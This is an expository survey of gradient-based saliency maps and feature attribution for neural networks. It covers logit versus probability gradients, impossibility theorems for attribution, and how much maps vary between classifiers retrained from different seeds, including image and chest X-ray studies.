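The experiments do not isolate the effect of g, since the extra objectives also changed the predictions and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The gradient penalty is not designed to model a density, yet it gave the best score in the table, so smoothness might explain the clearer maps. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalties. Srinivas and Fleuret tried other settings for score matching, one of which gave a GAN-test score of 85.64 per cent and an accuracy of 75.37 per cent, while another gave a GAN-test score of only 40.72 per cent, well below the standard network. They do not establish why ordinary training would produce a good density model, but suggest that stochastic gradient descent may itself tend to produce small gradients.

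A common test of saliency maps deletes pixels and measures the change in a logit. In Srinivas and Fleuret's account, that change equals the logarithm of a ratio of implicit densities, so it also depends on g. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead, and they advise practitioners to avoid maps based on logit gradients where possible.

### Comparing the classes instead

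An obvious reply is to differentiate a quantity that g cannot affect. The difference between two logits is one such quantity. In the example, S_1 − S_2 is 2·x1 for both classifiers, so both maps are (2, 0). The logarithm of the probability is another:

```
log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)
∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k·∇S_k = Σ_k p_k·(∇S_c − ∇S_k)
```

The probabilities p_k add up to one, so ∇g drops out. This leaves the gradient map for class c minus the average of the maps for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) derives the same formula, multiplied by p_c, for Grad-CAM maps of the probability, before Grad-CAM applies its final ReLU. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, a ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not. According to Cai, subtracting the map for "boxer" removes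 that region.

These gradients shrink when the network is confident. In the two-class example,

```
∇ log p_1 = (1 − p_1) · (2, 0)
```

At x1 = 1 this gradient is (0.24, 0). At x1 = 5, where p_1 is 0.99995, it shrinks to (0.00009, 0). Software that rescales each map to full brightness hides the shrinkage, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can dominate such small gradients. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classifies correctly with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but failed when applied to the probability. Cai therefore proposes differentiating S_c + log p_c, which keeps the map from vanishing but makes it depend on g again. For the two classifiers in the example, the maps at x1 = 1 would be (3.24, 0) and (0.24, 100).

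A difference between two logits does not shrink with confidence, but the user has to choose the second class. The pixels that raise "espresso" relative to "banana" may differ from those that raise it relative to "teacup". Subtracting the average of all the logits would also remove g, but it would give hundreds of irrelevant classes the same weight as the real competitors.

Integrated Gradients can use the probability because its path starts at a baseline where the network is usually less confident. In the example, the probability of class 1 rises from 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0) to 0.99995 at x1 = 5, so x1 gets a score of about 0.5 and x2 gets zero. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for methods that follow a path and logits for Grad-CAM, whose single gradient may vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports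 the reverse, that Grad-CAM and its relatives do better on probabilities and path methods do better on logits. Researchers have not settled on which output to use, so a published map is hard to interpret unless its makers state which one they differentiated.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for their typical images because probabilities also depend on the scores of the other classes. But those scores help explain why a network chose one class over the rest.

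### Models that agree only on the data

If two networks give the same probabilities throughout a neighbourhood of x, they have the same log-probability gradient at x. If they agree only on the data, their gradients can differ, as the example with equal features showed. When the data lie on a smooth surface in input space, networks that agree on the surface must have the same derivatives along it, but their derivatives in directions that leave it can differ.

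For images, most directions may lead off the surface. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) used a generative network to produce a version of MNIST whose images lie on a known 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. Classifiers that agree on all of this data can still have gradients that differ in 1,014 independent directions at each image. Bordt and colleagues split the maps of an accurate classifier into a part along the surface, which looked structured, and a part across it, which consisted of unrelated spots. They also report that good accuracy on new data does not by itself align the gradients with the surface.

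A biologist who wants to learn about the data cannot determine the part of the gradient across the surface by collecting more data of the same kind. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, note that even the best possible classifier is defined only on the surface. They prove that gradients lie close to the surface exactly when the model responds much less to small noise across the surface than to small noise in general. In their experiments, networks trained with a gradient penalty had this property, which may explain why that penalty did so well in the earlier study.

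Even functions that nearly agree at every input can have very different gradients. In an example adapted from Srinivas and Fleuret, adding 0.001·sin(100,000·x1) to a network's loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 at any input, but changes its derivative with respect to x1 by up to 100.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a more general theorem that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders of importance, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between them, so it can't be stable.

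### What a complete attribution leaves open

The map of a fixed network can also mislead users about its behaviour. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an engineer may want to know whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Both need to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether a user can infer this from the feature's score.

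Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the same as for Integrated Gradients, except that the average output over a baseline distribution replaces the output at a single baseline. A method is linear if, whenever f is a sum of separate functions f_j(x_j), each feature receives the score that the method would give to f_j alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Together, the properties determine the scores for such a sum:

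```
score_j = f_j(x_j) − E[ f_j(X_j) ],   X_j drawn from the baseline distribution
```

The score does not depend on the slope of f_j at x_j. Three models of a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, show this. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the first model computes x, the second computes 2 − x and the third is always 1. Below 0.8, each continues in a straight line to 1 at x = 0. All three models output 1 at both the input and the baseline, so their scores are all zero, although near the input one model rises, one falls and one is flat. If the first model's line reached −4 at x = 0 instead, its score would be 5, with no change in its behaviour near the input.

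Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction under two assumptions. The baseline distribution must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough for simple questions, such as whether the output rises or falls. For any such behaviour near x and any number, some model then has that behaviour and that number as its score. It follows that any rule for telling two behaviours apart from the score satisfies

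```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest such probability among all models with the second. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee better results than random guessing.

The plain gradient is better at detecting whether the output responds to very small changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues claim this for a single neighbourhood size that works for all models, which is too strong because a model can be flat at x and steep just beyond it. The claim holds if the size can depend on the model. Integrated Gradients credits a saturated feature based on the whole path from the baseline to the input, so the credit is a poor guide to how the output would respond to a small further change.

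Because a worst-case theorem does not show that scores mislead for the networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, then checked whether the attributions predicted whether the output would rise or fall, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because the features were single pixels and people usually read a saliency map for regions.

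Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, a user can try n random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the range has width δ and a relevant feature changes the output by at least ε somewhere in it, their formula for the sensitivity is

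```
sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ
```

The test never gives a false positive. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. Some methods need fewer evaluations because they blur or mask parts of the input, but Bilodeau and colleagues found it unclear for which tasks these methods provably work.

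## Image classifiers retrained from new random starting weights

Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a gradient map can change while every probability stays the same, and Lerma and Lucas suspected that ordinary training could produce such differences. To learn how much maps vary in practice, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained many image classifiers for the same task and compared their maps in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*.

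Their purpose was closer to the biologist's than to the loan applicant's. A pathologist might train a network to predict patient outcomes from tissue images, then study the saliency maps to find out which features matter. She can't learn anything about the disease from parts of the maps that would change with a different random seed.

### Measuring the noise

In the main experiment, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks with the ResNet18 architecture on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes such as golf balls, churches and parachutes. Each network started from new random weights. Their validation accuracies lay between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one of them. For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean μ_i and the standard deviation σ_i of every pixel's score across the networks, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

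```
r = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,   where ‖v‖ = √( Σ_i v_i² )
```

The signal is the mean of the networks' maps, and the noise is how far a typical map departs from that mean. The signal-to-noise ratio, r, also indicates how similar two networks' maps are. Each map is the mean plus a deviation, and the deviations of separately trained networks are unrelated, so the cosine similarity of two maps is roughly r²/(1 + r²). A ratio of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.5, and a ratio of 3 to 0.9. Thirty maps of pure noise would give a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, rather than zero, because averaging them doesn't cancel the noise completely.

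For gradient maps, the average signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets. The ResNet18 networks on Imagenette had a ratio of 0.59, so the noise was 70 per cent larger than the signal, and two networks' maps had a cosine similarity of only about 0.26. In one photograph of a golf ball, the areas highlighted in single networks' maps had almost no overlap with the average map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so they show how bad the problem can get, whereas the ratios are averages over the validation images. The ratio differed between classes but did not correlate with the quality of the predictions, so a good prediction does not indicate that the map would stay similar after retraining.

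Some of this noise may not affect the predictions. Woerl and colleagues differentiated logits, and adding the same function to every logit can change these gradients without changing the predictions. Any difference that arises this way is still included in the ratio as noise.

### Eight kinds of map

The same comparison for other methods gave these average ratios:

| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
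|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
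| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |

To save computation, Woerl and colleagues used a tenth of the validation images for Integrated Gradients and only 50 images for SmoothGrad and LIME, so small differences between those rows mean little. They applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients maps, not to plain gradients. Adding SmoothGrad raised the ratio somewhat on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette. SmoothGrad can make one network's map look cleaner without making it match the other networks' maps.

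SHAP had the lowest ratio in every column, and its 0.252 for VGG19 was not far above the 0.18 for pure noise. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that picks out precisely the features a network relies on would also make that network's peculiarities more visible, so they do not count the low ratios against SHAP. Such a method may suit a loan applicant better than a pathologist.

Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1. When applied to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, it differentiates through only an average and one linear layer, so it avoids most of the nonlinear steps that a pixel gradient passes through. Its map is also coarse, because a standard ResNet reduces a 128-pixel image to a 4-by-4 grid at that layer. This leaves little fine detail that could differ between retrained models.

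However, part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the ratio used to compare the methods. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so even unrelated maps have a positive mean. If every cell were the ReLU of an independent standard normal number, the maps would have nothing in common, but the ratio would still be 0.68. Grad-CAM's figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for signed maps. Woerl and colleagues did get a similar ranking when they checked four images with the structural similarity index, except that LIME did worse. They also found examples where the top-layer maps of two networks differed enough to suggest different explanations.

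### Initial weights, batches and architecture

A new seed changes both the initial weights and how the training images are grouped into batches. To separate these effects, Woerl and colleagues trained a set of ResNet18 networks from identical starting weights. These networks had an average ratio of 0.830, compared with 0.694 for networks with different starting weights. The highlighted areas still differed between networks that shared starting weights.

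The share of the noise that comes from the initial weights is smaller than these two figures suggest. When all the networks have the same start, whatever that start contributes is the same in every map and counts as signal. Let S be the squared norm of the mean map over all starts, B the variance between starts and W the variance among networks from one start. Then, roughly,

```
different starts:   S / (B + W) = 0.694²
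same start:         (S + B) / W = 0.830²
```

Solving these equations gives B/(B + W) ≈ 0.12, so the initial weights would account for about an eighth of the noise, and the batches and other random events during training for the rest. This is only an estimate, because it treats averages over many images as if they described one typical image and one typical start. The ratios are also not very precise, since the same architecture on the same dataset had a ratio of 0.589 in the main experiment instead of 0.694.

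To check whether the fast training schedule had also caused the noise, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 more networks with plain stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy was slightly lower, and the ratio was 0.79, up from 0.59. They regard the two results as similar. The noise does persist under ordinary training, but the higher ratio means the schedule may still affect the amount.

To study the effect of architecture, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks on Fashion MNIST for each combination of settings, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio grew roughly with the square root of network width, which they attribute to averaging over many parallel paths inside a network. Adding layers lowered the ratio. The largest drop came from introducing a nonlinearity, either ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

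The most consistent maps came from linear networks whose training problem is convex, so different runs can't end in separate local minima. Linear networks with more layers have a non-convex training problem, and their maps were noisier. Changing the nonlinearity, whether smooth or kinked, made little difference, and neither did adding batch or instance normalisation.

The effect of depth depends on the saliency method. On Imagenette, ResNet101's gradient maps were noisier than those of the much shallower ResNet18, but its top-layer Grad-CAM maps were more consistent.

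### How the start affects the finished network

The starting weights could leave a residue that training never removes, or determine which of several solutions training reaches. The earlier model with two equal features has a residue, because training never changes the difference between its two weights. If the two starting weights are independent random numbers with the same variance, a feature's gradient before training has a correlation of 0.71 with its gradient after training.

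Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that gradient maps often fail to mark the pixels that matter for the task. They then tested whether leftover randomness of this kind was the cause in real networks. On four sets of images, they plotted each pixel's gradient before training against its gradient after training. The two were uncorrelated, and the gradients after training were at least ten times as large. They conclude that the random initialisation has little effect on the final gradients.

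Their plots are good evidence against a simple residue of the initial gradient. If the whole initial gradient survived and training added something ten times as large, the residue would make up about 1 per cent of the squared length of the final map. In the main experiment by Woerl and colleagues, noise made up about 74 per cent. However, Shah and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on the squares of the weights, which erases the residue in the two-feature model, so residues may be larger in networks trained without one.

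The starting weights did have some effect in the experiment with identical starting weights, which makes the relevant comparison. The plots don't contradict this, because they compare a network with its own earlier state rather than with a network from another start. A lack of correlation also doesn't rule out dependence. For example, a random number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its own square but determines it exactly.

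The two studies suggest that the starting weights and the order of the batches both help to select the solution a network reaches. This fits what Woerl and colleagues saw when they viewed many networks' maps in succession, where the networks seemed to focus on different features of the same class, with some background noise. They do not claim to have settled the mechanism, since their results are also consistent with training amplifying small numerical errors.

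### Averaging over networks

The pathologist can reduce the noise by averaging the maps of several networks. If the networks are independent draws from the same training procedure, the signal stays the same while the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of their number n:

```
r(n) = √n · r(1)
```

If single networks have a ratio of 0.59, averaging the maps from about 12 networks raises it to 2, and averaging about 26 raises it to 3. Two laboratories that each averaged 12 networks would get maps with a cosine similarity of about 0.81, compared with 0.26 for single networks. Woerl and colleagues calculate that 30 networks raise the ratio 5.5-fold and 50 networks 7-fold. Where training that many networks takes too much computation, they point to top-layer Grad-CAM as the method least affected. Very small ensembles may not be enough, and they did not help in a study of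 chest X-ray networks.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear in the model, so averaging the maps of several networks gives exactly the map of a combined model whose logit is the average of their logits. If a hospital uses that combined model, the averaged map is as faithful to it as the method allows. However, the averaged map may not describe any of the individual networks. In the two-feature example, the maps (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) average to (1, 1), which is correct for the combined model but wrong for both of its members. Grad-CAM maps don't combine in this way because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which is not linear.

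Averaging can also conceal how the networks differ. If half of them recognise a dog by its head and the other half by its legs, the average map highlights both parts, although no network uses both. Publishing a few individual maps would reveal this. If a pixel raises the score in half of the networks and lowers it by the same amount in the others, its average is zero, as if the pixel were irrelevant. Publishing the standard deviation beside the mean would reveal the disagreement.

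Errors that all the networks share remain in the average. Shah and colleagues demonstrate one such error with images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information about the class. Ordinary networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly, and their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the pattern. But the networks' gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

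Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage because the map for one image shows where the evidence lies in other images. They prove, for a simplified version of the data, that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can reach an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear. The gradient correctly indicates that replacing the pattern with a digit could well change the output, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the network classified this particular image as a 1. Retraining from another seed would not correct this.

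Every network in the average has the same architecture and hyperparameters, so the average also depends on those choices. Woerl and colleagues would like to average over architectures too, but they see no obvious way to decide which ones to include.

### Abstaining when networks disagree

An ensemble can also abstain when the vote among its networks is too close. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) have n separately trained networks vote on a label, and the ensemble abstains if the lead of the first class over the second could be due to chance. At a threshold of 5 per cent, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, even when they all agree, because five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side 6.25 per cent of the time. With ten networks and two classes, at least nine have to agree. Black and colleagues prove that the ensemble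 has at most a 5 per cent probability of giving a label other than the one most such networks would choose.

They tested this on five tables of financial and medical data and two sets of images. In German Credit, a small dataset on loan applicants, at least two individual networks trained with different random seeds disagreed with each other on any given test case 57 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 10 per cent in the other datasets. Selective ensembles of ten networks never contradicted each other, but they abstained on 29 per cent of the German Credit cases and on 3 to 6 per cent of cases in the other datasets.

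Gradient maps varied between individual networks much more on some datasets than on others. For the same German Credit applicant, two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their five highest-ranked features. One network's maps for two different applicants shared 1.0, so the choice of network mattered almost as much as the choice of applicant. On Fashion MNIST, the structural similarity was 0.25 between two networks' maps for the same image and 0.50 between one network's maps for different images. But on microscope images of colon tissue, two networks' maps had a structural similarity of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.92. The ratios from Imagenette are therefore a poor guide to how noisy the maps will be for another task.

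Black and colleagues found that averaging the gradients made the maps more consistent, and that abstaining helped further on German Credit, where the ensembles abstained often. But their guarantee covers only the labels. They prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. The proof takes any bounded function and adds a constant where the label is positive and subtracts one where it is negative, which leaves the slopes unchanged except near the boundary between the classes. Networks that vote unanimously can therefore have very different maps. The averaged gradient also describes the networks' average score, although the ensemble decides by vote. Tiny changes to most inputs don't alter the outcome of the vote, so its gradient would be zero there.

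### Reporting only what all good models agree on

An averaged map still ranks every feature, including features that the individual models rank in different orders. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five neural networks trained on artificial data. The true function treats the features x1 and x2 identically, and both have the same value at the input being explained. The averaged SHAP scores nevertheless rank x2 above x1, at 4.65 against 3.90. Four networks gave this order. The fifth reversed it, but had the second-lowest test error, so there was no reason to ignore it.

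Laberge and colleagues propose reporting a statement only if it holds for every model in a given class whose error is below some tolerance. In all five networks of the example, x1 and x2 both matter more than x3, but the order of x1 and x2 varies, so the report leaves these two unranked. It also omits x4, a feature with no influence on the true function, because the sign of its score differs between networks. If every network in an ensemble meets the tolerance and the attribution method is linear, any reported ranking also holds in the averaged map.

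For linear regression, and for sums of curves that each depend on a single feature, the range of scores among all good models has an exact formula. The score of a feature can be written as a·ω, where ω contains the model's weights. If ω* is the best fit, L* its squared error and ε the largest error the user will accept, the score ranges over

```
a·ω* ± √(ε − L*) · ‖A^(−1/2)·a‖,   where A = HᵀH / N
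```

H is the matrix of inputs, after any transformation into curves, and N is the number of examples. The matrix A measures how strongly the data constrain each combination of weights, so a weakly constrained combination has a wide range. If two columns of H are equal, A has no inverse and the range for either feature is infinite. The weights (100, −98) fit such data as well as (1, 1), so the second feature raises the output in some good models and lowers it in others. Laberge and colleagues removed strongly correlated features before applying the method to house prices because they expected those features to increase the disagreement between models.

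In the house-price data, overall quality was the most important feature in all the good models for one of the most expensive houses. The order of the next three features, which described the two floors and the garage, varied between models. For the cheapest house, the models differed on whether the lack of a garage had lowered the predicted price. Only statements that hold for every good model are reported, so raising the tolerance, which admits more models, can remove statements but cannot add any.

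Laberge and colleagues can search the set of good models for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. Users of neural networks can compare only the networks they have trained, which may understate the disagreement. Even among these networks, requiring unanimity would remove most of a noisy gradient map. If a pixel's mean score is 0.59 times its standard deviation and the noise is normally distributed, the chance that 30 networks all give it the same sign is about 1 in 17,000. Networks are more likely to agree on the sign of a whole region's total score, if the noise in neighbouring pixels partly cancels.

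## Chest X-ray models retrained with a different seed or data order

A saliency map could help a radiologist check whether a network relied on the lungs or on something incidental. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, recall a pneumonia network that had learned to recognise a metal token in the image, which revealed the hospital an X-ray came from. Because some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia, the network still did reasonably well. A map that exposes such a shortcut describes one trained network. Watson and colleagues wanted to know whether the map would stay the same if the network were retrained with a change unrelated to the disease.

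### Identifying a model from its maps

The study used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays, and kept the 77,483 images with a label for oedema, or fluid in the lungs. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and 47.2 per cent were positive. The study fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 network from pretrained weights, so a new seed probably changed few of the starting weights beyond the output layer. As a baseline, it trained several smaller networks and a support vector machine on MNIST.

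The runs differed in the seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off at random during training. The dropout rate varied only on MNIST. All runs used the same architecture and the same split into training and test data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients produced the maps.

To compare two models a and b, Watson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the maps of both, with the task of predicting which model each map came from. If M is the accuracy of this classifier and α is the number of pairs of models, then

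```
separability:  S(a,b) = 2 · |M(a,b) − 0.5|
consistency:   C = 1 − (1/α) · Σ S(a,b)
```

A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a separability of 0 and a consistency of 1. For two convolutional networks trained on MNIST with seeds 1 and 12303, the classifier's accuracy was 0.973, so their separability is 2·(0.973 − 0.5) = 0.946 and their consistency is 0.054. The other five pairs among four such networks gave accuracies between 0.974 and 0.979.

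| Model | Data | Maps | Accuracy (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | MNIST | SHAP | 98.1 | 0.067 |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 98.3 | 0.025 |
| Larger convolutional network | MNIST | SHAP | 99.0 | 0.065 |
| Larger convolutional network | MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 99.0 | 0 |
| GaborNet | MNIST | SHAP | 95.0 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | SHAP | 99.4 | 0 |
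| Ensemble of 10 ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 99.1 | 0.219 |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 99.3 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 94.1 | 0.944 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 75.7 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7 | 0.168 |
| Ensemble of 3 DenseNets | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 80.8 | 0.337 |

GaborNet is a small convolutional network whose first layer can use only Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges. Consistency was similar whichever setting changed. For the fully connected network, it was 0.062 when only the data order changed, 0.066 when only the seed changed and 0.069 when only dropout changed.

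Watson and colleagues summarise these results as about 33 per cent consistency for the networks and 94 per cent for support vector machines. The first figure matches DenseNet-121 with SHAP on chest X-rays, where only the seed varied, and the second comes from MNIST. The contrast is larger on MNIST alone, where no single network scored above 7 per cent. A consistency of 33 per cent means that the classifier matched about 83 per cent of the SHAP maps to the right DenseNet, compared with about 92 per cent for Integrated Gradients.

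Two networks that are each right on 75.7 per cent of the X-rays could still disagree on up to 49 per cent of them, so some differences between their maps may occur where their diagnoses differ. Differing predictions cannot be the main explanation on MNIST, because two ResNet18 networks with an accuracy of 99.4 per cent can disagree on at most little more than 1 per cent of the digits, yet the classifier could tell their maps apart completely.

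### Small differences in many pixels

Watson and colleagues chose a classifier because they wanted to detect small changes that measures such as cosine similarity would miss. That sensitivity makes the scores hard to translate into what a doctor would see. Suppose the pixel scores of two models are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, but one model's mean is higher in every pixel by δ standard deviations. With d pixels, the best possible classifier has the accuracy

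```
M = Φ( √d · δ / 2 )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a shift of only 0.14 standard deviations per pixel is enough for an accuracy of 0.973. Nobody would notice this shift when looking at two maps side by side. Real pixel scores are correlated, so the formula doesn't estimate the actual differences, but it does show that a consistency near zero is compatible with maps that look alike.

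Watson and colleagues also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.73 and 0.82 for the same six pairs of MNIST networks. The maps are therefore distinguishable, but the differences between them could still be small, because even a tiny constant shift can completely separate two narrow distributions.

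In their supplement, Watson and colleagues plot the differences between two networks' normalised SHAP values for a random example of each digit, on scales that end at about 0.06 for some digits and 0.30 for others. For three random chest X-rays, the SHAP maps of two DenseNets differed in the lungs, around the heart and in the background. Watson and colleagues suspect that the background differences come from spurious correlations that each network learned separately. Differences in the lungs matter more to a radiologist, but three images are too few to show how common they are.

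The measure can also miss large differences, because the classifier is given one map at a time and never compares two maps of the same patient. For example, model A might highlight the left lung in a random half of the X-rays and the right lung in the rest, while model B always highlights the opposite lung. Both sets of maps contain the same mixture, so the classifier can only guess and the consistency is 1, even though the two maps differ for every patient. An explanation method that returned random numbers would get a perfect score for the same reason.

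This may explain a conflict with the results from Imagenette and CIFAR-10, where SHAP maps varied more between retrained networks than Integrated Gradients maps did. In the table above, SHAP is more consistent. Some versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples. Sampling noise lowers a signal-to-noise ratio, but it raises the consistency by hiding systematic differences from a classifier. On their poster, Watson and colleagues instead attribute the conflict to Integrated Gradients working with the network's weights. However, the exact scores of both methods depend only on the function that the weights compute.

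The 0.33 for X-rays and the 0.07 for digits aren't directly comparable either. How well a logistic regression can separate two sets of maps depends on how many pixels each map has and how many maps it is fitted on, and both differ between the datasets.

### Whether the models or the explanations vary

Watson and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the networks. To check the quality of the maps, they measured infidelity, which is how badly a map predicts the change in output when the input changes, and sensitivity, which is how much a map changes after a small change to the input. They also trained a new model to recognise the class from the maps alone. Consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and sensitivity (−0.3). They reason that if the maps are faithful, the differences can only come from the networks.

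The argument assumes that the maps are faithful, which the correlations don't establish. Implementation invariance supports the argument better. Apart from approximation error, a systematic difference between two models' SHAP or Integrated Gradients maps means that the two functions differ somewhere. If the function is a logit, though, the difference may never affect a probability.

Watson and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained from different seeds had very similar final layers but very dissimilar convolutional layers. They compared the layers using a technique that finds the directions in which two layers' activations are most strongly correlated. They attribute the networks' equal accuracy to the similar final layers, and their different saliency maps to the dissimilar earlier layers. Their explanation of the maps needs an extra assumption, because networks with different hidden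 layers can still have identical SHAP maps.

### Support vector machines and ensembles

The stability of the support vector machines fits the view of Watson and colleagues that randomness in training causes the problem. It is also expected mathematically. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem with a penalty on the squared weights, so there is one best solution, and a solver that reaches it returns the same model whatever the seed or data order. Surprisingly, the models' accuracy still had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points when only the data order was supposed to change, so the runs cannot all have solved the same problem exactly.

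Stable maps do not show that a model uses the right features. A support vector machine weights equally good features the same way each time it is trained, and it could also rely on the hospital's metal token every time. It was also less accurate on MNIST than any of the networks.

Ensembling raised consistency in one case, from 0 for single ResNet18 networks to 0.219 for the ensemble of ten ResNets trained to be diverse. On the X-rays, three DenseNets voting together were about five percentage points more accurate than one, but their maps were hardly more consistent. Averaging can require tens of networks, and Watson and colleagues used only three here, each trained on a subset of the data. The result for the other MNIST ensemble is uninformative because Integrated Gradients also gave a consistency of 0 for a single network.

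### Similarity and localisation on two other datasets

Directly comparing two maps of the same X-ray avoids the main ambiguity of the classifier. Arun, Gaw and colleagues compared maps this way for eight saliency methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in a radiology journal in 2021). They used 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia.

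Arun and colleagues measured repeatability as the structural similarity between the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility as the similarity between the maps of an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121. All the networks started with weights pretrained on ImageNet. To test localisation, they treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the abnormality, and compared these predictions with regions marked in the dataset. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the region that is highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two across all thresholds for counting a pixel as highlighted.

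| Measure | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, best method (XRAI) | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Repeatability, worst method (SmoothGrad) | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Repeatability of a localisation network | 0.976 | 0.802 |
| Reproducibility, best method (XRAI) | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Reproducibility, worst method | 0.169 (gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Localisation, best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
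| Localisation, worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Localisation, average of all marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Localisation by a localisation network | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores. The localisation networks, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia, were trained directly on the marked regions. Maps from two different architectures were usually less similar than maps from two copies of the same architecture.

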